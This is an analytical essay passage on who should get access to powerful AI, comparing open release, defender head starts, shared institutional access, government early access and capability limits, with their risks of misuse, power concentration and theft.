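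For risks such as engineered pandemics, the number of people with access matters more than the balance of power between them. Suppose one person in a million would try to start a pandemic, and AI would let one attempt in a hundred succeed. A billion users would make 1,000 attempts and cause ten pandemics. If only 10,000 researchers had access, the expected number of attempts would be 0.01. Nobody knows the real rates, but the good intentions of the other users would not prevent the ten pandemics in this example.

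Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is no money in it. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerge. Newton objects that an engineered pandemic would leave no chance to adjust. The historical record is also less reassuring than Zuckerberg suggests, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was not after money when it tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. If the biological attacks failed for lack of skill, AI could remove that obstacle.

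Allowing only governments to have the AI would not remove the danger either. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Faster vaccine development and controls on materials would help against states as well as individuals, so they are useful whoever has the AI.

### Five ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | Who gains power | Who can check them | What could go wrong |
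|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Individuals, especially those with the most computing power | Rivals with the same AI, police and courts | One user does irreversible harm |
| Release first to defenders | The developer and the organisations it chooses | Other developers, and the public after the head start | Defenders don't finish repairs in time |
| Access for several independent bodies | Legislators, auditors and company staff | One another | They collude, or a spy steals the model from one of them |
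| Unfinished models for government | Mainly the executive branch | Legislators and courts, if they know what it has | Officials use the AI against opponents |
| Limits on capability for everyone | Whoever sets and enforces the limits | Courts, legislators and foreign inspectors | Somebody breaks the limits in secret |

Release to everyone is the hardest arrangement to reverse, so whoever decides on it has unusual power. Zuckerberg says he should not make such decisions alone, and Meta will let its independent directors approve its safety criteria and review each release. But he controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

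#### A head start for defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends shaping access to AI so that it favours defenders, but warns that attackers may use open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build their own. *The Oracle's Gambit* found that releasing a model to defenders first was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of its simulations. Those simulations relied on estimates from language models, so the percentages deserve little weight.

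Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview shows the practical difficulty. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that by 2 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Some findings were not worth fixing. Maintainers of the program curl rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess.

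By then anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on one test of attacking browsers. A head start therefore needs to come with people and money for repairs, or it will end before most of them are done. The head start also gives the chosen companies an advantage over competitors that the developer left out.

#### Several independent bodies

The sharing that Forethought recommends addresses the danger of a coup without giving every citizen help with biology. But it does little for ordinary litigants unless one of the groups with access is a legal-aid service.

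More holders also mean more chances of theft. If each of ten bodies had its own copy and a 2% chance of losing it to spies in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 18%. The bodies could instead use the model on the developer's computers, but the developer might then be able to see what its auditors were asking, and could cut off their access.

#### Unfinished models for government

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Zuckerberg's plan would go further by giving the government partly trained models and providing technical staff to help officials protect critical systems.

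This is concentrated access too, and an official can use the same model to repair a flaw or to exploit it. America's National Security Agency kept one Windows flaw secret for years. In 2017 a group published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and the WannaCry attack, which used that tool, then disabled computers in British hospitals.

The head of state would control most of the officials with access, which would add to the risk of a coup. Giving legislators and courts the same models at the same time would reduce that risk and bring Zuckerberg's plan much closer to Forethought's.

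#### Limits for everyone

In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes limits that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

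OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. But training a model to persuade or use tools can make it more powerful without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity could miss some of the abilities that help win lawsuits and elections.

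If leading laboratories wrote the limits themselves, they would gain power and might choose limits that suited them. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The ban would cover AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence, so regulators might apply the ban to existing models.

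Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would create a department with great power over the AI industry. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect models, decide which ones companies may develop and order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet. A president who controlled the department could use it to favour friendly companies. An expert board would advise the department, but only Congress and the courts could overrule it. The bill is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing.

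Unlike the other arrangements, a limit that everyone obeyed would close the capability gap. If the leader stopped, rivals three months behind would catch up in about three months, although some users would still have far more computing power than others. But the more widely people obey a limit, the more anyone gains by breaking it. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that secretly kept improving its AI for a year while everyone else stood still would have AI that could handle tasks about ten times as long as its rivals' AI could. That is a far bigger advantage than a three-month lead gives in an open race. Limits without reliable inspection, including in other countries, could therefore produce the exclusive access that Zuckerberg fears.
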